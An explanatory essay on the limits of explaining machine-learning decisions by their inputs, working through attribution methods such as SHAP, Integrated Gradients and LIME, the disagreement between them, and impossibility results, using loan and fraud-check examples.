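# The limits of explaining machine-learning decisions by their input data

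## What it means to explain a decision by its inputs

Explaining a machine-learning decision by its input data means saying which parts of the data led to the output, and how. Banks and courts use machine-learning systems to estimate who will repay a loan or who will reoffend. The people being scored and the engineers who have to fix the systems often want to know why a person got a particular score. The research field that tries to answer them is called explainable AI, or XAI. It has produced many methods, but Karimi (2026) writes in *Position* that there is no consensus on how to achieve explainability.

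Here, a model is a function that takes an input, the data about one case, and returns an output, usually a number. The components of the input, such as a person's income or one pixel of an image, are its features. Developers choose the function's general form, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside it (the parameters) until the outputs fit a collection of past cases (the training data). Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers typically don't choose the parameter values themselves, so someone can build a model without knowing how it works.

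Here is a model small enough to run in one's head. A bank looks at three features of each applicant: yearly income in thousands of dollars, debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes to repaying debts) and years employed. From the records of past borrowers, the learning algorithm has arrived at the score

$$f = \text{income} - \text{debt ratio} + 2 \times \text{years employed}$$

and the bank lends if the score is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and 3 years of employment scores 40 − 30 + 6 = 16, and the bank refuses the loan. Real credit models use more features and rarely have a formula this tidy.

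### Four questions behind one "why"

"Why did the bank refuse me?" sounds like a single question, but it can mean at least four different things.

The applicant might be asking which features the output depends on. In the loan model, it depends on all three and not on anything else the bank may have on file, such as a postcode. Or the applicant might be asking what would change the result. An income of 54, a debt ratio of 16, or ten years of employment would each change it. Even in a model this simple, answering one question may not answer the other. For example, someone who learns only that income counts can't work out how much more income would be enough.

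A third question is how the model computes its output. For the loan model, the answer is one line of arithmetic. In general, though, knowing the output for every input doesn't show how a model computes it, because different procedures can give the same results. Zednik describes an experiment in which Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema studied neural networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5−((2−3)+7). One can reach the answer, −1, by working from the innermost bracket outwards (2−3 = −1, then −1+7 = 6, then 5−6 = −1) or by going from left to right and flipping the signs along the way (5−2 = 3, then 3+3 = 6, then 6−7 = −1). To find out which procedure the networks used, the researchers trained secondary networks to read off what the original ones were storing partway through a sum. The results fitted the left-to-right procedure better.

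Finally, one can ask why training produced a model that behaves this way. The loan formula doesn't show why a year of employment moves the score twice as far as a point of debt ratio. Explaining that requires looking at the past borrowers and the learning algorithm. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back from training. One prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This dependence makes sense only in light of the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

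None of the four questions is about whether the decision is right. An explanation is faithful when it accurately describes what the model computes, so a bad decision can have a faithful explanation. The textbook chapter *Explainability* (2024) points out that an explanation of a tool that predicts reoffending can show a judge that the tool treats people differently below 24 or above 40, without giving any reason to think those are the right ages. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, which correctly explains the trust but is a bad reason for it.

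### Different people need different answers

Which of these questions matters depends on who is asking. Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person doesn't know the elements of the system that are relevant to explaining what it does. Zednik then goes through the people around a machine-learning system, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues and a loan risk system as the running example.

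The bank teller who types in the application needs to know what the system does: which entries it takes, in what format, and which number to pass on. The employee who makes the final decision asks why, and so do the applicant, the past borrowers whose records went into training, and the regulator who checks for discrimination. Engineers ask how the system works because they have to change its behaviour. Occasionally someone asks where the data are processed, meaning on which hardware or in which country.

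Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, to ask which regularity in the world the model's behaviour tracks. In a well-known story, which Zednik thinks is probably apocryphal, a neural network learns to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but only because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. Sorting the photographs correctly is what the network does, and the difference in weather explains why it does so. In terms of the four questions above, this "why" covers both the features the output depends on and what in the training data made them useful.

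Other authors use the same words differently. Karimi also sorts explanations into "what", "how" and "why (not)", but uses "what" for the structure of the data and puts methods that score individual features under "how". In Zednik's scheme, closely related methods answer "what" and "why". It's safer to spell out the question an explanation answers.

On Zednik's account, there are many black box problems, and solving one person's may do little for another. A list of parameter values might help an engineer but be useless to an applicant. Zednik is fairly optimistic and argues that existing methods already make many systems transparent in the ways particular people need. But these needs have not been served equally. According to *Explainability*, a 2020 study found that by far the most common use of explanation methods was debugging, which developers do for themselves.

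### The main kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each feature for its share in one output by comparing the input with a reference. Suppose the bank's average past applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 25 and 5 years of employment, and so scores 35. The refused applicant scores 19 points lower, with 10 points due to lower income, 5 to higher debt and 4 to shorter employment. The feature scores depend on the reference. Compared with a recent graduate who has an income of 30, the same applicant's income counts in favour. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that this calculation (each coefficient times its feature value, minus the average of that product) gives the Shapley values of a linear model. Shapley values come from game theory and are the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods.

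A heatmap is an attribution laid over an image, with each pixel coloured by its score. One technique that Zednik discusses, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from a neural network's output to the pixels. At each layer, it uses the activity of the units and the strength of their connections to calculate how much each unit contributed to the layer after it. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the highlighted pixels in an image of a 2 look like a 2.

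A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the newsgroup example. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME deletes words at random, many times over, and gets the model's output for each damaged version. It then fits a linear model $g$ that uses only a small number of words, choosing the weights to make this sum small:

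$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a damaged version and $z'$ records which words remain. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so the imitation has to be accurate near the original text but can be poor elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues name two ways this can go wrong. First, the simple model may lack the terms it needs. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present or absent image patches will explain that. Second, if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear imitation.

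A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and the change is ideally as small as possible. Such explanations are appealing partly because one can give them without examining or explaining the model's internal logic.

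People tend to read more into a counterfactual than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in the bank who learns that a balance of 14,000 would have secured her loan. She plans to earn a bit more and save 5,000 a year, so in two years she'll have the money. But she'll also be 34 with a higher income, and the counterfactual applied only to her current age and income. Her plan assumes that 14,000 will still be enough after those changes, and that a larger balance would be at least as good. Either assumption can fail if the model has an irregular boundary between approval and rejection. In a small model that Günther and colleagues trained on German credit data, one applicant's explanation amounts to advice to build up savings of 100 marks, but the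 advice is valid only if the applicant doesn't also open a checking account.

All of these explain a single decision rather than the model's whole behaviour. Suppose the bank adds a rule refusing anyone with a debt ratio above 50. Income then makes no difference for an applicant at 60, although it still determines the outcome for many other applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that a feature can matter a lot overall but not at all near a given input, or the other way round.

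They are also methods for use after training, on a model that nobody can read. The alternative is to train only models that people can read from the start. *Explainability* gives the example of a scorecard for predicting reoffending, which adds up points for five factors based on age and earlier arrests. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets one point. This is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no further arrest. Anyone who reads the card can also see that sex and race play no part, that the prediction would be the same at any age above 24, and that it would flip if she were 23. These explanations are all correct, and each gives different information.

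Molnar readily admits that there is no sharp line between readable models and explanation after the fact. A reader can understand each coefficient of a linear model with hundreds of features, but hardly the model as a whole. The attribution for the loan applicant was also calculated after the fact, even though the model was readable.

### Practical and principled limits

Some limits on explanation are practical, meaning that more time, money, data or access would remove them. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, but under three seconds on a laptop to explain one from a model made of 1,000 decision trees. At ten minutes each, explaining a million images would take one machine about 19 years. Faster hardware or a more efficient method would remove this obstacle for anyone who wants to check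 every decision.

Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to a person who cannot possibly know its relevant elements. Zednik observes that this impossibility is practical, because it depends on how much time, money and computing power the person has, so better tools can reduce it.

Even someone who can run the model on any input and read every parameter faces a limit in principle. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions can't all hold at once: the system operates in a complex environment, it performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. More computing power doesn't help, because the conditions contradict one another.

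Giving up any one of them does help. The loan formula is interpretable, and it is a completely faithful explanation of itself. If it also predicted repayment well, the theorem would imply that lending is not a complex environment in the relevant sense. In a complex environment, a bank could keep the formula if it accepted worse predictions. For most applications, Suzuki and Wang instead recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the purpose at hand.

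Every principled limit on explanation is conditional. It rules out a certain kind of explanation under certain assumptions about the model, the question or what counts as an acceptable answer, and it does not apply where those assumptions fail. Any statement of the limit therefore has to include them. The claim "Nobody can explain this model" omits them, so readers can't tell whether the obstacle is a theorem or a lack of computing power.

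## What counts as using an input

The refused applicant scored 16 on the bank's loan formula. Anyone can read the formula, but which of its three features mattered most for this applicant depends on what "mattered" means.

Using an input could mean local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its current value (the partial derivative, or gradient). An extra year of employment adds 2 points and an extra thousand dollars of income adds 1, so employment comes first. But this ranking depends on the units. If the bank counted employment in months, each month would add a sixth of a point and employment would come last.

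Using an input could also mean contributing to the result relative to a reference. When the reference is the average past applicant, income contributes the most, with 10 of the 19 missing points, and employment contributes the least.

Using a feature could also mean that it was necessary to the decision, so that the bank would have decided differently but for that feature. The bank lends at a score of 30. The applicant would score 26 with an average income and nothing else changed, 21 with only the debt ratio made average, and 20 with only employment made average, so the bank would have refused the loan in each case. By this test no feature mattered on its own, even though an applicant who was average in all three would have got the loan.

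Finally, a feature can carry information about the output without being in the formula. Postcode has zero sensitivity and zero contribution, and changing it does not affect the score. But if high earners cluster in certain postcodes, someone who knows only an applicant's postcode can still predict the score better than by guessing.

Two of these meanings can give different results even when a model has a single feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the output by 0.993, almost to its upper limit of 1. But the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, with a slope of 0.034, so a method that reports the slope there will present the model's only feature as nearly irrelevant.

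### Dividing the credit when features interact

In most machine-learning models, unlike the loan formula, what one feature contributes depends on the others. Take a fraud check that outputs 1 (hold the payment) if at least one of two warning flags is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a payment has both flags on, so the output is 1, and the reference is a payment with both flags off. How much did each flag contribute?

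Suppose the flags go on one at a time. Whichever goes on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over the possible orders, so each flag gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For a model with $d$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already in place when feature $i$ joins, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ in place. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. (With 20 features there are already about a million subsets, so software often works from a sample of them.)

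The formula is appealing because, as Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953, it is the only rule under which the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. When the total is the output minus the average output on the reference, the adding-up property is additive completeness.

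So each flag gets half the credit for holding the payment. But neither flag was necessary, because the output is still 1 if only one of them is turned off.

If the fraud check instead holds a payment only when both flags are on, the flag that goes on first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. But turning off either flag now releases the payment. The two checks have identical Shapley values at (1,1), even though each flag was necessary in this check and neither was in the earlier one.

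Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a method for models with gradients, such as neural networks. Instead of switching features one at a time, it moves all of them together in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$. It averages the sensitivity to feature $i$ along the way and multiplies by the distance that feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

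These scores also add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the flattening curve, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the feature gets full credit. For the either-flag check, the smooth function $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ gives the right output at all four corners. Its slope in $x_1$ is $1-x_2$, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path, so each flag gets 0.5 again, even though the slope at (1,1) is 0.

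The scores depend heavily on the reference. For the both-flags check, written as $x_1x_2$, Sarpong and Commey show that moving the reference from (0,0) to (1,0) changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, even though the model and the input stay the same. For images, a common default reference is all zeros, which is usually a black picture. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the model recognises an animal by its black fur. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero reference and an average reference gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

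### What stands in for an absent feature

Shapley's theorem is about $v$, not the model. To calculate $v(S)$, someone has to decide what the model outputs when some features are absent, because most models don't define such an output. The loan formula, for example, can't return a score for "income 40, the rest unknown".

One option is to fill the gaps from a fixed reference, as in the fraud example. Another is to fill them with values drawn from the data without regard to the known features. Researchers call this the marginal or interventional rule:

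$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for random draws of the rest. The conditional or observational rule instead draws the missing values only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If the features are independent of one another, the two rules give the same result. If not, they can disagree about whether the model uses a feature at all. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The input to explain is (1,1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the two features.

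| Features known to be 1 | $v$ with independent replacement | $v$ with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. Under independent replacement, knowing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ as uncertain as before, so $x_1$ adds 0.5 and $x_2$ adds nothing, whichever comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

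Under conditioning, learning that $x_2 = 1$ also tells us that $x_1 = 1$. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. The feature $x_2$ therefore gets half the credit even though it doesn't appear in the model.

This doesn't violate Shapley's third property. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the property guarantees a score of zero to features that never change $v$, and under conditioning $x_2$ does change $v$. The property doesn't guarantee a score of zero to features that never change $f$.

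### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues take the example as proof that conditioning is the wrong rule. They distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the program. Even if income and postcode are linked in the world, an engineer can enter a different postcode and leave the income unchanged. If the question is how the inputs affect the output, the known features should keep their values while the others vary as they usually do, which is independent replacement. This method doesn't require a theory of how the features affect one another outside the computer.

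Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP scores by conditioning and used independent replacement only as an approximation, because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the correct definition, and that researchers who brought the approximation closer to conditioning therefore made the method worse.

The practical case for independent replacement is that applicants need to know what will change their score. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement than with the one from conditioning. This is a weaker test than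 it sounds, because independent replacement was almost certain to do better. For a linear model like this one, it gives each feature a Shapley value exactly equal to the change in output when that feature is set to the average. Still, the experiment shows that conditioning can lead applicants to spend effort on features that the model barely uses or doesn't use at all.

The case for conditioning starts with the unrealistic inputs that independent replacement can create. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, repeats an example from Hooker and Mentch in which shuffling the pregnancy column of a medical dataset makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contains nothing like them, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, and the importance assigned to pregnancy depends partly on those predictions.

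This objection is stronger if we compare $f = x_1$ from the two-feature example with $g = x_1x_2$. Since the features are always equal, $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input that occurs. Conditioning gives both models scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Independent replacement gives 0.5 and 0 for $f$ but 0.25 and 0.25 for $g$, a difference that comes entirely from the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. Someone who cares only about decisions on real cases could reasonably ask why that difference should count. An engineer could answer that $f$ and $g$ are different programs, and that the difference will matter if a faulty form ever submits (1,0).

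Conditioning also suits people who study the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditioning spread credit back over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did. They could also spread the credit by using independent replacement on an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features.

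Crediting an absent feature can also be useful. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index no credit, but conditioning gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, that credit would be a warning that other features might be acting as proxies for it. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

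Watson thinks the two sides disagree only because they are answering different questions. In Watson's account, independent replacement is the right way to test whether a diagnostic model relies on a patient's race, while finding which biological marker accounts for the disease, assuming the model is right, requires taking the dependence between features into account. This seems correct as far as it goes, since neither calculation contains a mistake. But calling conditioning "true to the data" overstates what it shows. A score of 0.25 for $x_2$ means that $x_2$ is informative, not that it causes anything. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning with interventions in an assumed causal diagram of the features. The result matches independent replacement if a common cause links two features, and it matches conditioning if the features influence each other in a cycle. So even questions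 about the world have no default rule, and answering them requires some causal knowledge that the model doesn't supply.

### How often the methods disagree

Practitioners usually encounter these issues when two explanations contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

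The interviewees didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

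They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on seven features from criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. For a classifier of news stories, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels.

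Much of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks. On the defendant data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. One would expect this pattern if the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure local sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input measure contribution relative to a reference. The loan formula has the same split, with employment ranking first by sensitivity and last by contribution. Changing the reference in that formula can also reverse a feature's sign, as the applicant's income contributes +40 against a reference of zero and −10 against the average applicant.

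How people handle disagreement between explanation methods is more worrying. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked participants how they resolved it at work. Half of those who had met the problem used personal rules of thumb, such as picking the most recent or best-documented method, and another 36% had no way of resolving it. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines these two groups and is based on 14 people.

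*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, reports that a single method can also give different results when its settings change, and that the choice of reference can strongly affect the result. It adds that closely agreeing methods can still all be wrong. Agreement can also mislead in the either-flag check, where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give each flag 0.5, but it would be a mistake to conclude that both flags were necessary. Attributions can also differ substantially between models with identical predictions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets.

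### Fixing the question first

If all this is right, asking which attribution is correct makes no sense until someone has said what the attribution is supposed to measure. The most constructive reply is to say it, every time. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution depends on up to five choices:

- the value function, which is the rule for absent features
- the reference
- the path from the reference to the input
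- the perturbation distribution, meaning which altered inputs a method such as LIME tries out
- the conservation rule, which governs what a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation passes back through a network's layers

On their account, a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Before reporting a disagreement, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their value functions and references, and measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. Most of the comparisons in Krishna and colleagues' study would fail the second check because the methods differ in their value functions or references.

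Mathematical results support the idea that a few choices account for much of the disagreement. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) study methods that fill in absent features, and find that disagreement comes from how a method divides up interactions and whether it respects dependence between features. They prove that if two such methods fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between their scores comes entirely from interactions. One of their examples contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Averaged over $X_2$, the effect of $X_1$ on its own is zero, but a method that credits $X_1$ with the whole interaction gives it $3x_1x_2$. They resolve this by explaining cases with $X_2 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$ separately, so that both methods give $3x_1$ and $-3x_1$ respectively.

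Splitting the data like this makes the methods agree by narrowing the question, sometimes too far. Among payments with flag 2 on, the either-flag check always outputs 1, so every method agrees that flag 1 contributes nothing. But flag 2 also contributes nothing, because each payment is now compared only with others that have flag 2 on. The result no longer explains why the bank held the payment.

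Sarpong and Commey turn their five choices into a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers the question (which output, what counts as a feature, which reference), the method (the rule for absent features, the path or sampling plan, the properties it guarantees, the approximation error) and the evidence (a sanity check, a test of faithfulness or stability, the known weaknesses that apply). Their one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model lists 14 features, a reference of 1,000 training cases and independent replacement. Sarpong and Commey also warn in it that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio, because the two have a correlation of 0.71. A data scientist with two such paragraphs could often see at once why two explanations differ. The checklist is a proposal, and someone still has to choose which question to ask.

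An attribution may not be correct for any question. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on guided backpropagation, a way of making heatmaps. Replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers left its heatmaps looking much the same, so they can't be a good guide to what that network learned. In a test called ROAR, researchers delete the features that a method ranks highest, train a new model and see how much accuracy it loses. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites ROAR results in which many popular methods ranked features no better than chance. This evidence is less direct because the new model can make up for a deleted feature with a correlated one, so the test measures the information left in the data more than what the original model used. The same paper cites a theorem by Han and colleagues that no single attribution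 method can approximate every model's behaviour faithfully, so there is still reason to choose a method for the task after ruling out the broken ones.

Even with full reporting, a person may be unable to answer their question from the scores. Suppose the two fraud checks are both explained using Shapley values, with a reference of (0,0) and no sampling error. The customer whose payment the bank held wants to know whether it would have gone through without the first flag. It would have under one check but not the other, yet the two flags score 0.5 each under both. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved a general theorem about this gap between attributions and the effects of changing inputs. The simplest way for the bank to answer the customer is to turn the first flag off and run the check again.

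## What attribution scores say about changed inputs

The customer whose payment the bank held wanted to know what would have happened without the first flag, which couldn't be determined from a Shapley value of 0.5. People often use attribution scores to answer this kind of question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses a patient's feature scores to predict what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

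Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be worthless in more than the occasional fraud check. Their theorem covers a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement.

### What the theorem rules out

Take a question about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether the output rises or falls when the applicant's income goes up a little. Someone who sees the attribution scores but not the model has to answer it, using any rule they like. The rule's sensitivity is how often it correctly answers "rises", measured on the rising model that it handles worst. Its specificity is the same thing for "falls". The theorem has four premises:

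1. The method has additive completeness, so the scores sum to the output minus the average output on the reference.
2. The method is linear: if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. When a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, one can therefore score each feature from its own curve.
3. The reference gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
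4. The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these premises, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

This amounts to random guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time is correct for 70% of the rising models and 30% of the falling ones. Since 0.3 = 1 − 0.7, this guesser already reaches the bound, and no way of reading the scores can do better in the worst case.

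The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of a method that is both complete and linear. Some later papers misreport it as showing that no method can be both, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Switching to another method of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

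### Opposite behaviour, same score

The proof finds two models that receive the same score but differ in exactly the behaviour asked about. To apply it to the loan applicant, who has an income of 40 (in thousands of dollars), suppose for simplicity that income is the only feature and that the reference is a single applicant with an income of 50.

Model A outputs the income itself, so it gives 40 for the applicant and 50 for the reference. Model B also gives 40 and 50 at those two points, but its output falls from 42 to 38 as income rises from 38 to 42, then climbs in a straight line to 50. By completeness, income gets a score of 40 − 50 = −10 in both models. But for the applicant, an extra thousand dollars raises the output of model A by 1 and lowers the output of model B by 1.

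A rule whose only input is the −10 has to treat the two models alike. If it answers "rises" with probability $q$, it is right about model A with probability $q$ and about model B with probability $1-q$. These probabilities sum to 1, and the worst-case probabilities can't be higher, which gives the bound.

The general proof does the same thing for any behaviour near the input. Completeness ties a feature's score to the average output on the reference, and some of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood. So one can leave the curve alone near the input and bend it elsewhere until the average gives the desired score. The third premise matters because if the whole reference lay inside the neighbourhood, there would be nowhere to bend the curve. With several features, linearity lets one bend each feature's curve separately.

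*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same mechanism to criticise SHAP. It can change the SHAP scores at will by changing a model's outputs in regions irrelevant to the prediction. In one example, the only features that influence the prediction get scores of zero.

### When the sign misleads

Model B looks contrived, and one might hope that smooth, ordinary functions behave better. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a reference that is equally likely to be $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$ (about ±0.775). The output at 1 is 0. On the reference, $x^2$ is always 0.6 and $x$ averages zero, so the average output is 0.6. The attribution is therefore

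$$f(1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0 - 0.6 = -0.6$$

But the slope, $2x - 1$, is +1 at this point. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11.

A negative score doesn't mean that raising the feature lowers the output. Even in the bank's linear formula, the applicant's income scores −10 although more income would help, because a helpful feature scores negative whenever it is below average. Checking whether the input is above or below average corrects for this in a linear model, but not here. Since $x$ is above the reference average of 0, a negative score in a linear model would mean that $x$ has a negative coefficient and that lowering it raises the output. Here, lowering $x$ to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. The score of −0.6 comes mostly from the reference value on the far side of the curve, −0.775, where the output is about 1.37.

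The score and the slope can have opposite signs without finely tuned numbers. For $f(x) = x^2 + bx$ with the same input and reference, the score is $0.4 + b$ and the slope is $2 + b$, so their signs differ for every $b$ between −2 and −0.4.

Changing the reference can also flip the sign of an attribution score, as it did for the applicant's income, while the slope stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2 = 4$. If the other people's values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −16 + 13 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope at 4 is −8 in both cases, so lowering $x_2$ would improve this person's score, whoever else is in the data.

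A single illustrative insurance case in *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) suggests how attribution scores could mislead a customer. A model predicts a loss ratio (claims relative to premiums) of 0.40 for one policyholder's building, against an average prediction of 0.32. The policyholder can change only four of the ten features in the SHAP explanation, and the scores of those four sum to about −0.002. A search over altered inputs still found four sets of changes that would lower the prediction, to between 0.17 and 0.34. A customer who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to gain from changing these features. Three of the four sets replace the current basement type, even though its score of −0.041 means that it already lowers the prediction relative to the average. The two results are consistent because the scores compare the building with the average prediction,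 while the search compares it with other versions of the same building.

### A score of zero

Someone looking for a spurious signal, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, wants to know instead whether the model uses that feature at all. If the feature's SHAP value is zero for every case in the data, it seems safe to conclude that the model doesn't use it. Data scientists do something similar when they average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages.

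Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this isn't safe. They construct a function that visibly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on all the data. The effect also appears in a much smaller model,

$$f = 4x_1x_2 - x_1$$

Suppose a quarter of the cases in the data have $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, a quarter have $(-1, 0)$ and half have $(0, 1)$. The outputs are −1, 1 and 0 respectively. The first two kinds of case differ only in $x_1$, so $x_1$ alone accounts for the difference between their outputs.

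With independent replacement, the Shapley value of $x_1$ for the case (1, 0) is zero. The average output with nothing known is 0. If $x_1 = 1$ is known and $x_2$ is drawn at random, the average output is 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, so adding $x_1$ first contributes +1. If $x_2 = 0$ is known first, the average is 0, and adding $x_1$ brings the output to −1, a contribution of −1. These two contributions average to zero. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is also zero for (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −1 for (1, 0) and +1 for (−1, 0), although $x_2$ is 0 in both cases.

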